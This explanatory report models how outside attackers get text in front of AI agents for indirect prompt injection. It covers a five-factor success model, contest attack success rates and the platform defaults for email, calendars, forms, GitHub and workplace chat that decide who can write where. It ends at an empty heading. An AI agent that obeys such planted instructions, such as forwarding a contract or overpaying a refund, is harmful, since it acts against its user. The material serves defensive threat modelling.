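# What an outside attacker needs in order to place text where an AI agent will read it

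## How outside text reaches an agent, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool might search a mailbox, open a web page, look up an order or send a message. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and plans sequences of actions that change something outside the conversation. What an agent reads matters for security because the text can steer those actions.

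Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarize the inbox. The assistant calls a mail tool, which returns the ten newest messages. The software around the model adds them to the context, which is the text the model has available when it decides what to do next. The context now contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and ten emails. The emails come from colleagues, shops and one person the user has never heard of. If the stranger's email tells the assistant to forward a contract to an outside address, the model may do it even though the user didn't ask for that.

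Researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone with no authority to direct an agent places instructions (the payload) in content the agent reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces the problem to the agent's context, which mixes instructions with retrieved data and has no enforced boundary between them, whereas conventional software keeps code and data apart. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives much the same diagnosis in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

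Whether a sentence is an injection depends on its source's authority as well as its wording. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe an email asking for details of a stock market listing, which may be a legitimate request if it comes from a colleague but an attack if it comes from anyone else. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, extend the point to text that contains no command. In their example, a buyer in a refund dispute submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99, while the platform's own order record authorises $899.99. The buyer has only asserted a number, but has no authority to set it, and an agent that believes it will overpay. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) also defines the attack by the source's lack of legitimate authority. These definitions all start with text that the agent already encounters and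 don't cover how it got there.

### Five conditions

Before the stranger's email can do any harm, five things have to go right for the stranger, in this order.

1. Writing. The attacker can make text appear on the surface, meaning the kind of place from which the agent reads. For an inbox, the address is usually enough. For a company's internal chat it is not.
2. Acceptance. The platform accepts the text. A spam filter may divert the email, or a detector built to catch injections may block it.
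3. Survival. The text survives length limits and conversion. A mail tool might cut long messages short, or return only subject lines, and then the part that mattered never arrives.
4. Retrieval. The agent retrieves the text. An assistant that fetches the ten newest messages does not see the eleventh, and an assistant that searches for a project's name sees only what matches.
5. Obedience. The model does what the payload asks.

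Different people control these conditions, and any of them can stop the email without help from the others. The platform's operator decides who may write and what to filter, and the tool's developer decides what to cut. The agent's designer and the user's question determine what the agent fetches, and the model's developer trains the model to refuse.

### The conditions as a product

Write W, A, S, R and O for writing, acceptance, survival, retrieval and obedience. The chance that one attempt succeeds is then

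P(success) = P(W) × P(A | W) × P(S | W, A) × P(R | W, A, S) × P(O | W, A, S, R)

where the bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance of clearing one condition among the attempts that have cleared all the earlier ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker has a working address 90% of the time, the filter passes half of what arrives, the text survives conversion intact 80% of the time, the assistant fetches the message 5% of the time, and the model obeys 20% of the time. The formula then puts the chance that a sent email succeeds at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0036, or 0.36%. A benchmark that put the payload straight into the context would report 20%, more than fifty times as much, because it would measure only how often the model obeys.

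In this example, the product is low mainly because the assistant reads only some of the messages that get through. If it read all of them, the product would rise to 7.2%. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so where the attacker cannot write at all, it doesn't matter how likely the model is to follow planted instructions.

Obedience is also the factor that changes with every new model. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that, in one test without safeguards and with extended thinking, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% on Opus 4.8 to 3.70% on Opus 5. If the other factors stayed the same, this more than eightfold drop would shrink the whole product in the same proportion, but it would not change who can send an email.

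### What published success rates measure

Researchers usually summarise an experiment by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the payload asks. Most published rates estimate only the last factor. *IterInject* (2026) defines the attacker's goal as maximising the probability that the agent takes the target action at some step, given that what the agent observes is already the payload. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes that the attacker has write access and that the agent fetches the content in its normal work. *AgentSecBench* (2026) also assumes an attacker who can write or influence what the agent retrieves. Zhang and colleagues restrict their attackers to sources that a buyer, a vendor or an outside contributor would control. These attackers do not know the user's task and cannot make the agent reach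 the decision they want to corrupt, so each test case pairs the attack with a task that does reach it. The resulting success rate is conditional on that pairing.

A developer who wants to know whether a new model resists injection better than the old one should hold delivery fixed. But a reader would be wrong to take the result as the chance that a real-world attack succeeds.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the mail tool returns a marketing message with the participant's text inserted. The attempt succeeds if the text causes the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Across the whole contest,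 success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation before they wrote and knew the exact action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks work.

That seems right about delivery, but less so about skill. The rate is successes divided by all attempts, including clumsy ones, and a practised attacker would send only the best payload. When CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose to 81%, from 11% for the strongest existing attack.

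*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) counted how many attacks passed each stage between submission and success. Contest participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message to a fixed address. Each email had to be retrieved, get past any detector in use, and trigger the sending tool with the right recipient and content. Of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase, 362,000 reached the model's context, largely because two of the four levels always included the attacker's email. About 180,000 escaped detection, 7,200 of those triggered the tool, and 3,000 got every detail right, which is under 1% of all submissions. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, are now old.

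Their counts also show why the formula needs its "given that". Of the 183,000 emails that the detectors caught, 34,000 (19%) triggered the tool, compared with 4% of those that escaped. Presumably blunter instructions are more likely both to work on the model and to be detected. Multiplying the overall rates of escape and success would therefore overestimate how often an email achieves both. About 49% of all submissions went undetected, and about 6.7% of all retrieved emails, detected or not, produced a fully correct tool call. The product is 3.3%, four times the 0.8% that occurred. The totals pool forty combinations of model, defence and inbox layout, so part of the gap may come from differences among those combinations rather than from the emails' wording.

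### Cheap tries

Whether a success rate of 0.36% keeps an agent safe depends on how much time, money or standing each try takes. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 97% for p = 0.0036 and n = 1,000. For a 95% chance of success, an attacker needs 14 tries at the benchmark's 20% rate and about 830 when facing all five conditions. If each try is an email, a short script can make the extra tries. If each try takes a purchase or a new account with a verified phone number, the need for extra tries may be the whole defence. Friction, meaning anything that makes placing text take time, money or standing, or makes it fail some of the time, therefore protects little where each try takes little of these.

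The last column of the table shows what the one-try rate would imply if tries were independent, but the measurements show that real tries are not. CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 tries on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, with extended thinking and without safeguards. The newest numbers here, for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

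| Model and source | One try | Repeated tries | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
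| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

In every row, repeating an attack helps the attacker, but less than it would if the attempts were independent. This is probably because the average success rate combines very different cases. Some combinations of payload and task succeed nearly every time and others almost never, and repeating an attack that almost never works gains little.

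These figures cover only whether the agent obeys. The earlier conditions probably make the outcomes of repeated attempts even more closely linked. A filter that rejects a message once will tend to reject its copies, and a mail provider that blocks the sender after the tenth email ends the series. Retrieval is the clearest example. The invented 5% could mean that every assistant fetches the stranger's email one time in twenty, or that one assistant in twenty always fetches such emails and the rest never do. The average is the same, but if assistants divide like that, friction protects a particular target much better than it protects everyone at once. A thousand emails to one user would succeed at most 5% of the time, while single emails to a thousand different users would still have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

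Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who may learn from failure. In the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, teams that eventually beat a level needed on average 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as judge. They got feedback on every submission and faced no penalty for failing. A stranger who writes to a real inbox will often get no reply, so later emails may be no better than the first.

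### Five attacker positions

How many tries an attacker gets, and at what price, depends largely on where the attacker stands.

A stranger has no account on the platform and no relationship with the victim. For an inbox, this means anyone who has the address. The holder of a free account has registered on a platform open to anybody and can post whatever ordinary users can. Registration may take a minute, but the platform can close the account, which ends any remaining attempts through it.

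A member or business contact has something that another person had to grant, such as a seat in a shared workspace, supplier status in the purchasing system, or an open order. Zhang and colleagues model several attackers of this kind, including vendors, partners and clients who share a workspace with the victim's company. These attackers can write where a stranger cannot, but only in the sources their role lets them reach. A failed attempt may end the relationship, and a supply contract is harder to replace than an email address.

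An attacker who owns the content or site controls the whole page, document or repository that the agent reads. They can always place text there, and on a site they run themselves, no moderator can block it. The difficulty is getting an agent to retrieve the text, because the agent may never open it.

A provider runs a service the agent depends on, while an insider works inside the victim's organisation. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* covers injection from the provider's side. In the inbox case, Chang and colleagues describe two people who send the same instruction, one from outside the organisation and one from within, and an assistant that reads both emails for the same summary. The system treats only the inside email as trusted, so restrictions on untrusted content do not apply to it. An attacker's position can therefore affect how likely the agent is to follow an instruction, as well as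 how likely the instruction is to reach it.

Surveys of agent security often group attackers more coarsely. Chu distinguishes external attackers, semi-trusted principals and supply-chain attackers. The external class covers anyone without access to the system who can plant content in the agent's surroundings, so it groups strangers with people who sign up for free accounts and people who run hostile websites. All of them are outsiders, in the sense that they start with no account, membership or relationship in the victim's systems and no compromised machine there, but they need quite different things to get their text read by an agent.

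An outside attacker can also gain an insider's access, for example by stealing an employee's password and writing as that employee. In that case, the prerequisite to count is the theft.

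## Platform rules: what a stranger can write

Whether a stranger can write to a surface depends first on how the platform treats people it has no record of. Some surfaces exist to take text from strangers. A sales team wants enquiries from customers it has never met, and a software project wants bug reports from whoever finds the bug. An outsider can place text in email, calendar invitations, web forms, support tickets, public code repositories, server logs and their own web pages without anyone's consent, and needs a free account at most. These surfaces differ in whether the text ends up where an agent looks and in how easily the attacker can try again.

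### Email

To send an email, a person needs the recipient's address and either an account with a mail provider or their own mail server. Addresses are rarely secret, since people print them on business cards and many companies build them from first and last names. The recipient doesn't have to approve the sender. A message that gets past the spam filter appears in the inbox, where an assistant can fetch it before the recipient sees it.

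Administrators of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office suite for organisations, can limit which outside emails get through by writing mail flow rules, which delete or quarantine messages that meet set conditions, such as having a sender outside the organisation. A company could block all outside mail, but it would lose mail from customers and suppliers too, so few are likely to try.

The stranger can send a second email with almost no extra effort or money until the recipient or the provider blocks the address. After that, the stranger needs a new address, which may mean opening another free account.

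### Invitations in Google Calendar

The sender of a calendar invitation writes its title, location and description. The sender also picks the date, which affects when an assistant will retrieve the event. A stranger's email soon drops out of the ten newest messages, but an assistant that fetches Thursday's meetings will return a stranger's Thursday event no matter how long ago the invitation came, as long as the event is on the calendar.

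Google gives users three settings for that last point. The table follows Google's undated help page *Manage invitations in Calendar* as it stood in April 2026. Two details come from Google's announcements of the stricter settings, Google (2021) and *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022).

| Setting | Stranger's event on the calendar | Stranger's invitation in the inbox |
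|---|---|---|
| From everyone | At once | Yes, if the organiser sends an email |
| Only if the sender is known | After the user accepts | Yes |
| When I respond to the invitation in email | After the user responds | Yes, even if the organiser chose not to send an email |

With "From everyone", an event can apparently reach the calendar without any email, so a mail filter would have no message to check. But if the stranger sends the invitation to a Google Group, a shared address for several people, each member still has to respond by email before the event appears.

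The stricter settings keep the stranger's event off the calendar but leave its text in the inbox. If an assistant can read only the calendar, either setting keeps the stranger's text from it until the user responds. But many assistants read both the calendar and the inbox. Ask Gemini in Chat, which Google (2026) launched on 26 August, searches a user's Gmail, Drive and Calendar. An assistant like that can still find the text in the inbox, where only the spam filter could have blocked it.

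A known sender is someone in the user's organisation, someone in their contacts, or someone they have interacted with before. Google doesn't define interaction, but it tells users whose contacts still show up as unknown to check that their account saves contact details when they interact with people. A reply to an email probably counts. If so, the setting protects recruiters and sales representatives, who routinely answer strangers, less than engineers who seldom write to outsiders. Each reply may turn a stranger into a known sender, whose next invitation goes straight onto the calendar.

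A user who has chosen one of the stricter settings can also let people with permission to view or edit events on their shared calendar see all invitations, including those the user's own calendar doesn't yet show. Google offers this for colleagues who manage someone else's invitations. An assistant that works for such a colleague might therefore read a stranger's text in an invitation that the calendar's owner has never accepted. People who can see only when the user is free or busy get no event details.

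Invitations also give the sender some feedback, which a stranger who writes an ordinary email often lacks. According to Google, organisers by default receive an email when a guest responds, as well as automatic replies such as out-of-office messages. Senders may also learn from the known-senders setting that they aren't in the user's contacts. An attacker can use this feedback to confirm that the address works and may learn which setting the user chose, but can't tell from it whether an agent read the event.

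#### Which setting applies

Sources disagree about which setting a new account starts with. thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of an August 2026 Google announcement, gives "From everyone" as the default in Google Workspace, Google's suite for organisations. According to *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, which the scheduling company Calendly updated on 1 September 2026, Google by default adds events automatically only if the user has interacted with the sender. Figueiredo writes in the help pages of Zeeg, another scheduling service, that the known-senders setting is on by default "for some users".

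Figueiredo's version would reconcile the other two if the default setting varies between accounts. Scheduling companies also have a reason to write mainly about accounts with the filter on, because that is where their customers' bookings go missing. For organisations, "From everyone" looks like the more likely default, though the evidence is a second-hand summary.

Until this August, administrators could not enforce a stricter choice. They could "only choose the default value", as Google (2026) put it in a weekly recap of its changes. According to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*, as it stood in June 2026, they could set that default for the whole organisation or for one department, but any user could override it. Since 14 August, according to thenote.app, administrators can also limit which settings users may pick, so a company can now rule out "From everyone". Personal Google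 accounts have no administrator, so the owner makes the choice.

Changing the setting affects only new invitations. If a stranger has already added an event for a date in December, it stays on the calendar after the company tightens its rules, and an assistant that looks up that date can still read it.

In August, Google also made a second attempt harder. When a user blocks someone in Google Calendar, Google now removes the current event and stops further invitations from that person. According to thenote.app, the block works only against Google accounts. If the sender uses another service, the user has to block the address in Gmail, which stops all of that sender's email, including messages that create events. Either way, the stranger can come back with a new account or address. The user also has to notice the event before blocking anyone, and someone who leaves their calendar to an assistant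 may not look.

### Invitations in Microsoft 365

Microsoft's users have less choice. In Exchange, the mail and calendar system behind Outlook, the AutomateProcessing setting determines what happens to an incoming meeting request. For a person's mailbox the value is AutoUpdate, which puts the request on the calendar as tentative. According to Microsoft's undated reference page *Set-CalendarProcessing*, as of January 2026, an administrator can't change that value on a user's mailbox. A stranger's event can therefore appear on the calendar before the user opens the invitation.

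Administrators have looked for a way round this. Samuel (2025), in *Clarification on AutomateProcessing Behavior for User, Shared, and Resource Mailboxes*, asked on Microsoft's forum whether one existed, and an independent adviser replied that user mailboxes are stuck on AutoUpdate and suggested mail flow rules instead. According to another answer on Microsoft's forum, Outlook's own option for adding events from email concerns bookings and reservations that Outlook detects in messages, and it has no mode that keeps an invitation off the calendar until the user accepts. AdminDroid, which sells administration tools for Microsoft 365, reports that an administrator can run the command that switches processing off, and the new value may appear in Exchange, but Exchange still processes invitations to users as before.

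The remaining option is a mail flow rule, which blocks the invitation before it reaches the mailbox. According to AdminDroid, the rule has to cover both meeting requests in Exchange's own format and event files attached to ordinary emails, because a rule that covers only the first lets the second through. The rule also blocks real invitations from clients and suppliers unless the administrator maintains a list of trusted domains. A company that takes all these steps prevents strangers from placing invitations on its calendars.

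Removing an invitation after it arrives is harder than blocking it. Exchange stores the email and the calendar entry separately, so deleting the email leaves the event in place. Administrators can delete both at once through Microsoft's security software, Defender, but AdminDroid warns that this doesn't remove events created from attached files. A filter that catches the email an hour late may therefore not prevent an agent that reads the calendar from seeing the text.

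Exchange treats meeting rooms more strictly than people. A room has its own mailbox, and by default Exchange rejects requests to it from outside the organisation. If an administrator lifts that restriction and the room accepts bookings automatically, Exchange still, by default, removes attachments and the message body and replaces the subject with the organiser's name. An agent that reads the room's calendar would find little more than a name and a time. Microsoft could evidently do the same for people's calendars, but people need to know what a meeting is about.

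On both platforms, acceptance may not involve a human. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that users can instruct Copilot, its AI assistant, in ordinary language to accept, follow, decline or remove meetings automatically. Once a user switches this on, an agent handles invitations before any person has judged them, so a rule that the user must accept first no longer guarantees human review.

### Web forms and support tickets

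A stranger can usually submit a contact form on a company's website without an account, using only a browser and plausible entries for the required fields. Customer databases such as Salesforce can generate these forms and turn each submission into a new record, with the visitor's words in fields for name, company and message. No employee has to approve the record first. When a salesperson asks an agent to summarise the day's enquiries, the agent will read the stranger's text as part of the company's own data.

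The company can add a test to keep out automated submissions, require the visitor to confirm an email address, or hold new entries in a queue until an employee has checked them. Only the queue puts a person between the stranger and the agent. But it takes staff time for every enquiry, and the company may have bought the agent to save that time.

Support tickets work similarly. Help desks commonly open a ticket from an email or a form, though some companies ask the customer to sign in first. If signing in requires a purchase, the attacker has to become a customer. An agent that sorts new tickets is designed to read them first, so nobody has to approve the attacker's text before the agent sees it.

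*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots that search a knowledge base, a store of company documents, before answering. It assumes that an outside attacker can write to that store through legitimate channels, and gives reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages as examples. For a review or a ticket, the attacker first has to submit the text, which is easy. The company then has to copy it into the store, which depends entirely on how the company built its chatbot. A help desk that adds only articles written by its own staff blocks this route, even if anyone can open a ticket. If the company does copy tickets in, one ticket can reach every customer whose question retrieves it.

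### Public code repositories

Anyone can read a public repository on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software. A person needs a free account to open an issue (a report or request addressed to the project) or comment on one. By default, the text appears immediately, without approval from the people who run the project. A coding agent asked to work through open issues will find it.

An outsider can propose a change to a project's files, but it becomes part of the code only when someone with write permission merges it. A stranger therefore can't directly place text where an agent will read it if the agent reads only the files in the main version of the code, but can if the agent also reads issues and proposed changes.

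Maintainers can turn issues off, block an account, lock a conversation, or temporarily restrict who may take part, for example to people who have contributed before. A blocked attacker needs another account, and a new one won't work while the project admits only earlier contributors. Open-source projects depend on strangers for bug reports, though, so they have reason to keep that restriction brief.

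### Server logs

Any visitor to a website can leave text in its server logs. A web server usually records the address of each requested page, and many also record the text that the visitor's browser sends to identify itself. The visitor's software supplies both. The visitor doesn't need an account. The request doesn't have to succeed either, because servers also record requests for pages that don't exist.

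Operators keep logs partly to see what unwanted visitors do, so requiring approval before an entry is written would defeat the purpose. An administrator can choose which fields to record, and can remove or mark outside text before passing the log to other software. Blocking a visitor's network address makes a second attempt slightly harder, though the blocked request may still leave an entry.

Most agents never read logs, so a stranger's text in a log matters only where a company has assigned an agent to read them, for instance to explain why a site went down or to look for signs of an attack. An agent looking for attacks will pick out unusual entries, which may make it more likely to read the stranger's text.

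### Pages the attacker owns

Someone who wants a web page under their own control needs a server or an account with a hosting company, many of which offer free plans. The victim cannot control what the page contains. The hosting company can take the page down if someone complains, but only after it has been published.

Getting the agent to open the page is the harder part, as with anything the attacker owns. The agent might reach it through a search result, a link in something else it reads, or an address from the user. Ahmed and colleagues account for this by having their attacker publish the page and then depend on the chatbot's retrieval software to find it.

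An organisation can switch off the agent's browsing or restrict it to approved sites. If the list of approved sites is short, the attacker's own page is useless, and the attacker would have to find a way to write on one of the listed sites.

### Access, defaults and repeat attempts

Blocking works only against someone the platform can recognise. A blocked attacker loses an account or an address on email, calendars and code sites, but a web form that accepts anonymous visitors has no account to block. The table lists what each surface requires, ignoring spam filtering.

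| Surface | Account needed | Consent needed | Default for strangers | Cost of a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Any mail account or server | None | Delivered to the inbox | Another email; a new address after a block |
| Google Calendar, "From everyone" | Google or other mail account | None | Event on the calendar at once | Another invitation; a new account or address after a block |
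| Google Calendar, known senders only | Google or other mail account | The user's, to reach the calendar | Invitation in the inbox only | Same as above |
| Google Calendar, after response | Google or other mail account | The user's, to reach the calendar | Invitation in the inbox only | Same as above |
| Microsoft 365, a person's calendar | Any mail account or server | None | Tentative event on the calendar | Another invitation; a new address after a block |
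| Microsoft 365, a room's calendar | Any mail account or server | The administrator's | Request rejected | Pointless unless the administrator changes the setting |
| Web form | Usually none | None | New record in the database | Another submission |
| Support ticket | None, or a customer account | Usually none | New ticket | Another ticket |
| Public issue or comment | Free account | None | Published at once | Another post; a new account after a block |
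| Server log | None | None | Entry in the log | Another request |
| Attacker's own page | Hosting account or own server | None from the victim | Online, but the agent has to fetch it | An edit to the page |

### Settings in use and agents' connectors

Platform documentation lists the available settings, but not how many organisations keep them. The New School, a university in New York, recommends in *Manage Invitations in Google Calendar* that its users have events added only after they respond to the invitation, and advises against the permissive "From everyone" setting. This advice isn't evidence of how many users followed it.

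For an agent that reads only calendars, the missing number, the share of users on "From everyone", is roughly the chance that a stranger's event meets the first condition. That chance would be 0.9 if nine users in ten had the setting and 0.1 if one in ten did, so the product of the probabilities for all five conditions would differ ninefold, even with the same model and payload.

Platform rules also mainly describe what people see in the platform's own interface. An agent often reads through a connector, which is software that requests data from the platform and passes it to the model, and the connector's developer decides what to request. For example, Google can show colleagues with the right permission the pending invitations that its stricter settings keep off the user's calendar, so the calendar system evidently stores them. A connector might leave them out, as the user's own view does,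 or return them alongside accepted meetings. Google's announcement of Ask Gemini in Chat lists Calendar among the sources the feature searches, but doesn't specify whether that includes invitations the user hasn't accepted.

A mail connector may likewise search the junk folder, and a code connector may return comments that maintainers have hidden from ordinary readers. The agent would then read text that a person would not have seen. A connector can also be stricter than the human interface, for instance by returning the titles and times of meetings but not their descriptions. To find out how a given agent's calendar connector behaves, someone has to send an invitation from an unknown address and check what the connector returns.

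## Platform rules: what needs an account, a membership or a relationship

An outsider usually can't write in a company's internal chat, private code or team documents until someone inside gives them access. Some public platforms only let people write after earlier activity there, such as a purchase or an accepted contribution.

### Shared documents

An attacker can put text into a victim's file storage by sharing a file of their own or by editing a file the victim already trusts.

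Sharing a file with someone takes little more effort than emailing them. Anyone with a free Google account can write a document in Google Drive and share it with the victim's address, unless the victim's organisation has restricted this. Google's *Help prevent Drive spam and phishing* describes scammers who do this, and warns that their links can also appear in the notification email that Drive sends to the recipient. That email comes from Google, so people may trust it, and a mail rule aimed at unknown senders may let it through.

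Google tries to block such spam. Administrators can also stop outsiders from sharing files with their users, or allow sharing only with trusted domains, according to Google's *Manage external sharing for your organization*. In the second case, an attacker would need an account at one of the company's trusted partners. But administrators have to restrict incoming files as well as outgoing ones, because Google treats these as separate options.

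By default, Drive also puts a warning label on files that an outsider owns or can open. An agent benefits only if its connector passes the label on. Google leaves the label off if one of the organisation's own Google Groups can open the file, even when that group has outside members.

To edit an existing file, the attacker needs permission. In Google Drive, the owner can share a file with named people or with anyone who has the link, and can choose whether they may view, comment or edit. According to the University of Michigan's *Best Practices for Sharing in Google Drive*, a commenter can add comments and suggestions, while an editor can change the text and share the file with others. An attacker may therefore be able to get access from any editor. If the link allows editing, the attacker needs only the link. Permission to comment may also be enough if the agent's connector returns comments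 with the document.

A stranger can easily share a new file, but an agent may never open it. Getting permission to edit the team's handbook is much harder, but an agent that answers staff questions from the handbook will open it repeatedly.

If an administrator turns off external sharing, outsiders lose access even to files they could already open, though the change can take up to 24 hours. Text they have already written in those files presumably stays there until someone deletes it. Google Calendar's stricter settings affect only new invitations.

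### Workplace and group chat

On the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams, a stranger who knows an employee's email address can ask to start a direct conversation, but the employee has to accept first, according to Slack and to Microsoft's *Accept, block, or delete chat or meeting requests*. The connector determines whether an agent can read anything in a request that its user hasn't accepted.

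According to Slack, employees of companies on its Pro and Business+ plans can by default accept invitations from any organisation, while those on Enterprise plans can accept them only from organisations that Slack has verified. Customers can set stricter rules. The University of Michigan's *Unable to Accept Slack Connect Invitations Error* explains that members get an error if they try to accept an outside invitation in a workspace where they aren't administrators.

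By default, Teams allows chats with any outside organisation that also permits them, unless that organisation has only trial subscriptions. The default for free personal accounts is less clear. Microsoft's reference page describes external access as on by default, but Microsoft's *Introducing simplified admin controls to manage external collaboration in Teams admin center* (2025) includes personal accounts only in a mode called Open. In that notice, the current defaults for enterprise and education customers correspond to a stricter mode called Controlled. If those customers block personal accounts, a stranger needs an account at an organisation with a paid licence, and buying a licence leaves a payment record.

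Once the employee accepts, the stranger can write to that employee but can't post in the company's channels. An agent that summarises the employee's direct messages could read the stranger's text, while one that follows only a project channel could not.

On Teams, an outsider can also add an employee to a group chat, and the employee can again accept, block or delete the request. Existing groups are riskier if any participant can add people, because one participant can then expose every other participant's agent to the newcomer's messages. Researchers have also used existing groups to attack running agents.

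#### Connected organisations, guests and full members

People outside a company can write in its channels in two main ways: from their own employer's account in a channel the two organisations share, or from a guest account the company gives them.

In Slack Connect, Slack's service for shared channels, the outside organisation has to accept an invitation. Slack notes that administrators on both sides may also have to approve it, depending on their settings. Administrators can also choose when to accept invitations automatically. The outside organisation may not have to pay. According to Slack's *Secure External Collaboration*, partners on a free plan can join channels hosted by Enterprise+ customers, and eligible partners of other paying customers get a 90-day trial.

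The company can allow these outsiders only to post, or to post, invite others and do more. The difference hardly matters at first for prompt injection, because Slack lets both groups send messages and add files. According to Slack, people who share a channel can also message each other directly without an invitation, so an outsider admitted to a channel can message everyone in it directly.

Slack allows guests only on paid plans, and only owners and administrators can invite them, though ordinary members can submit requests. A guest can read and post only in the channels the company chooses. Colleagues can see on the guest's profile who sent the invitation and, if the account has a time limit, when it ends.

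Slack's default is looser for full members. According to Slack, any member except a guest can invite new members unless the company requires an administrator's approval. An attacker who persuades one employee to send an invitation could therefore get wider access than a contractor. A company that manages its staff accounts carefully has probably changed this default, but a small one may not have.

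Teams restricts guest invitations less. Guest access has been on by default since February 2021, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Teams now has guest access on by default*. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation, anyone in the organisation, including guests, can invite other guests by default. A supplier's employee with guest access could therefore invite someone whom nobody on the organisation's own staff has met.

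| Writer | Slack default | Teams default |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger, by direct message | Recipient must accept; Enterprise plans require a verified organisation | Recipient must accept; trial-only organisations can't make contact |
| Connected organisation, in a shared channel | Needs an invitation; administrators may have to approve | No access for enterprise and education customers |
| Guest | Owner or administrator must invite | Anyone in the organisation can invite |
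| Full member | Any existing member can invite | Administrator must create the account |

### Code hosting

Only people the owner has added can read a private repository or open issues in it. An outsider's text gets in only if something brings it there, such as a help desk that copies customers' tickets into the project's tracker.

Maintainers of public repositories can temporarily limit who may post, and GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes three levels. The mildest shuts out accounts less than 24 hours old, unless they have contributed before. The next admits only people who have contributed to the main version of the code, and the strictest admits only collaborators, who have write access. Each limit lasts between 24 hours and six months. Excluded users also can't edit their earlier comments while the limit is in force, which prevents an attacker from rewriting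 a harmless comment during that time.

This year GitHub added controls that don't expire. Since February, maintainers have been able to turn off pull requests (proposed code changes) or restrict them to collaborators, according to GitHub. In June, GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests someone without write access can have open, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). On 29 June, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced the same collaborators-only option for new issues. The announcement covers opening issues, not commenting on existing ones, so a stranger can probably still comment unless the maintainer also sets an interaction limit.

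GitHub made the February changes because of the volume of contributions, not to prevent prompt injection. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how contributors in the days of mailing lists had to subscribe, learn the project's customs and format a change correctly. That effort discouraged people who had no real interest in the project, but it also excluded some who might have helped. The new settings let maintainers restore some of the barriers that pull requests removed.

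#### Approval for first-time contributors

According to GitHub, a maintainer has to approve a first-time contributor's pull request by default before it can run workflows, which are automated jobs such as tests. The title, description and proposed code appear without approval as soon as the contributor submits the pull request, so an agent that reads open pull requests can see them.

The rule matters more if a workflow starts the agent, because the agent may then have to wait for a maintainer to approve the run. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the changes first, especially any to the workflow files. A maintainer looking for dangerous code may still overlook a sentence in the pull request description that is meant for an agent.

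GitHub always runs workflows triggered by the pull_request_target event, whatever the approval settings, because they run in the context of the project's existing code, which GitHub treats as trusted. If a project starts its review agent this way, the agent can read a stranger's text before any maintainer has looked at it.

### Forums and wikis

Some forums make new accounts wait before posting. GitHub's community forum announced a one-month trial that barred accounts less than 24 hours old from posting (jricciardi, 2023, *Temporary Interaction Limits on New Accounts*). GitHub then made the rule permanent, reporting in *User accounts now must be at least 24hrs old to post* that spam and off-topic posts had fallen by nearly 70%.

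That is a large effect for a one-day wait, but the figure probably overstates the protection against a planned attack. It includes off-topic posts, some of which may have come from sincere newcomers who gave up. An attacker who plans ahead can register several accounts the day before.

Reputation takes more work to earn. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has long required 50 reputation points to comment on other people's posts. Users earn these points mainly when others vote for their contributions. But a new user can post an answer without them, so the threshold does little to keep an attacker's text off a page an agent reads.

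Wikis often let anyone edit most pages and protect the ones that attract disruptive edits. On the English Wikipedia, editing a semi-protected page normally requires an account that is at least four days old and has made ten edits, while extended protection requires 30 days and 500 edits. Meeting the second threshold could take weeks of work, and other editors can still undo the attacker's change within minutes. A company's internal wiki is more like a shared document, since the attacker first needs an account from the company.

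### Marketplaces and payments

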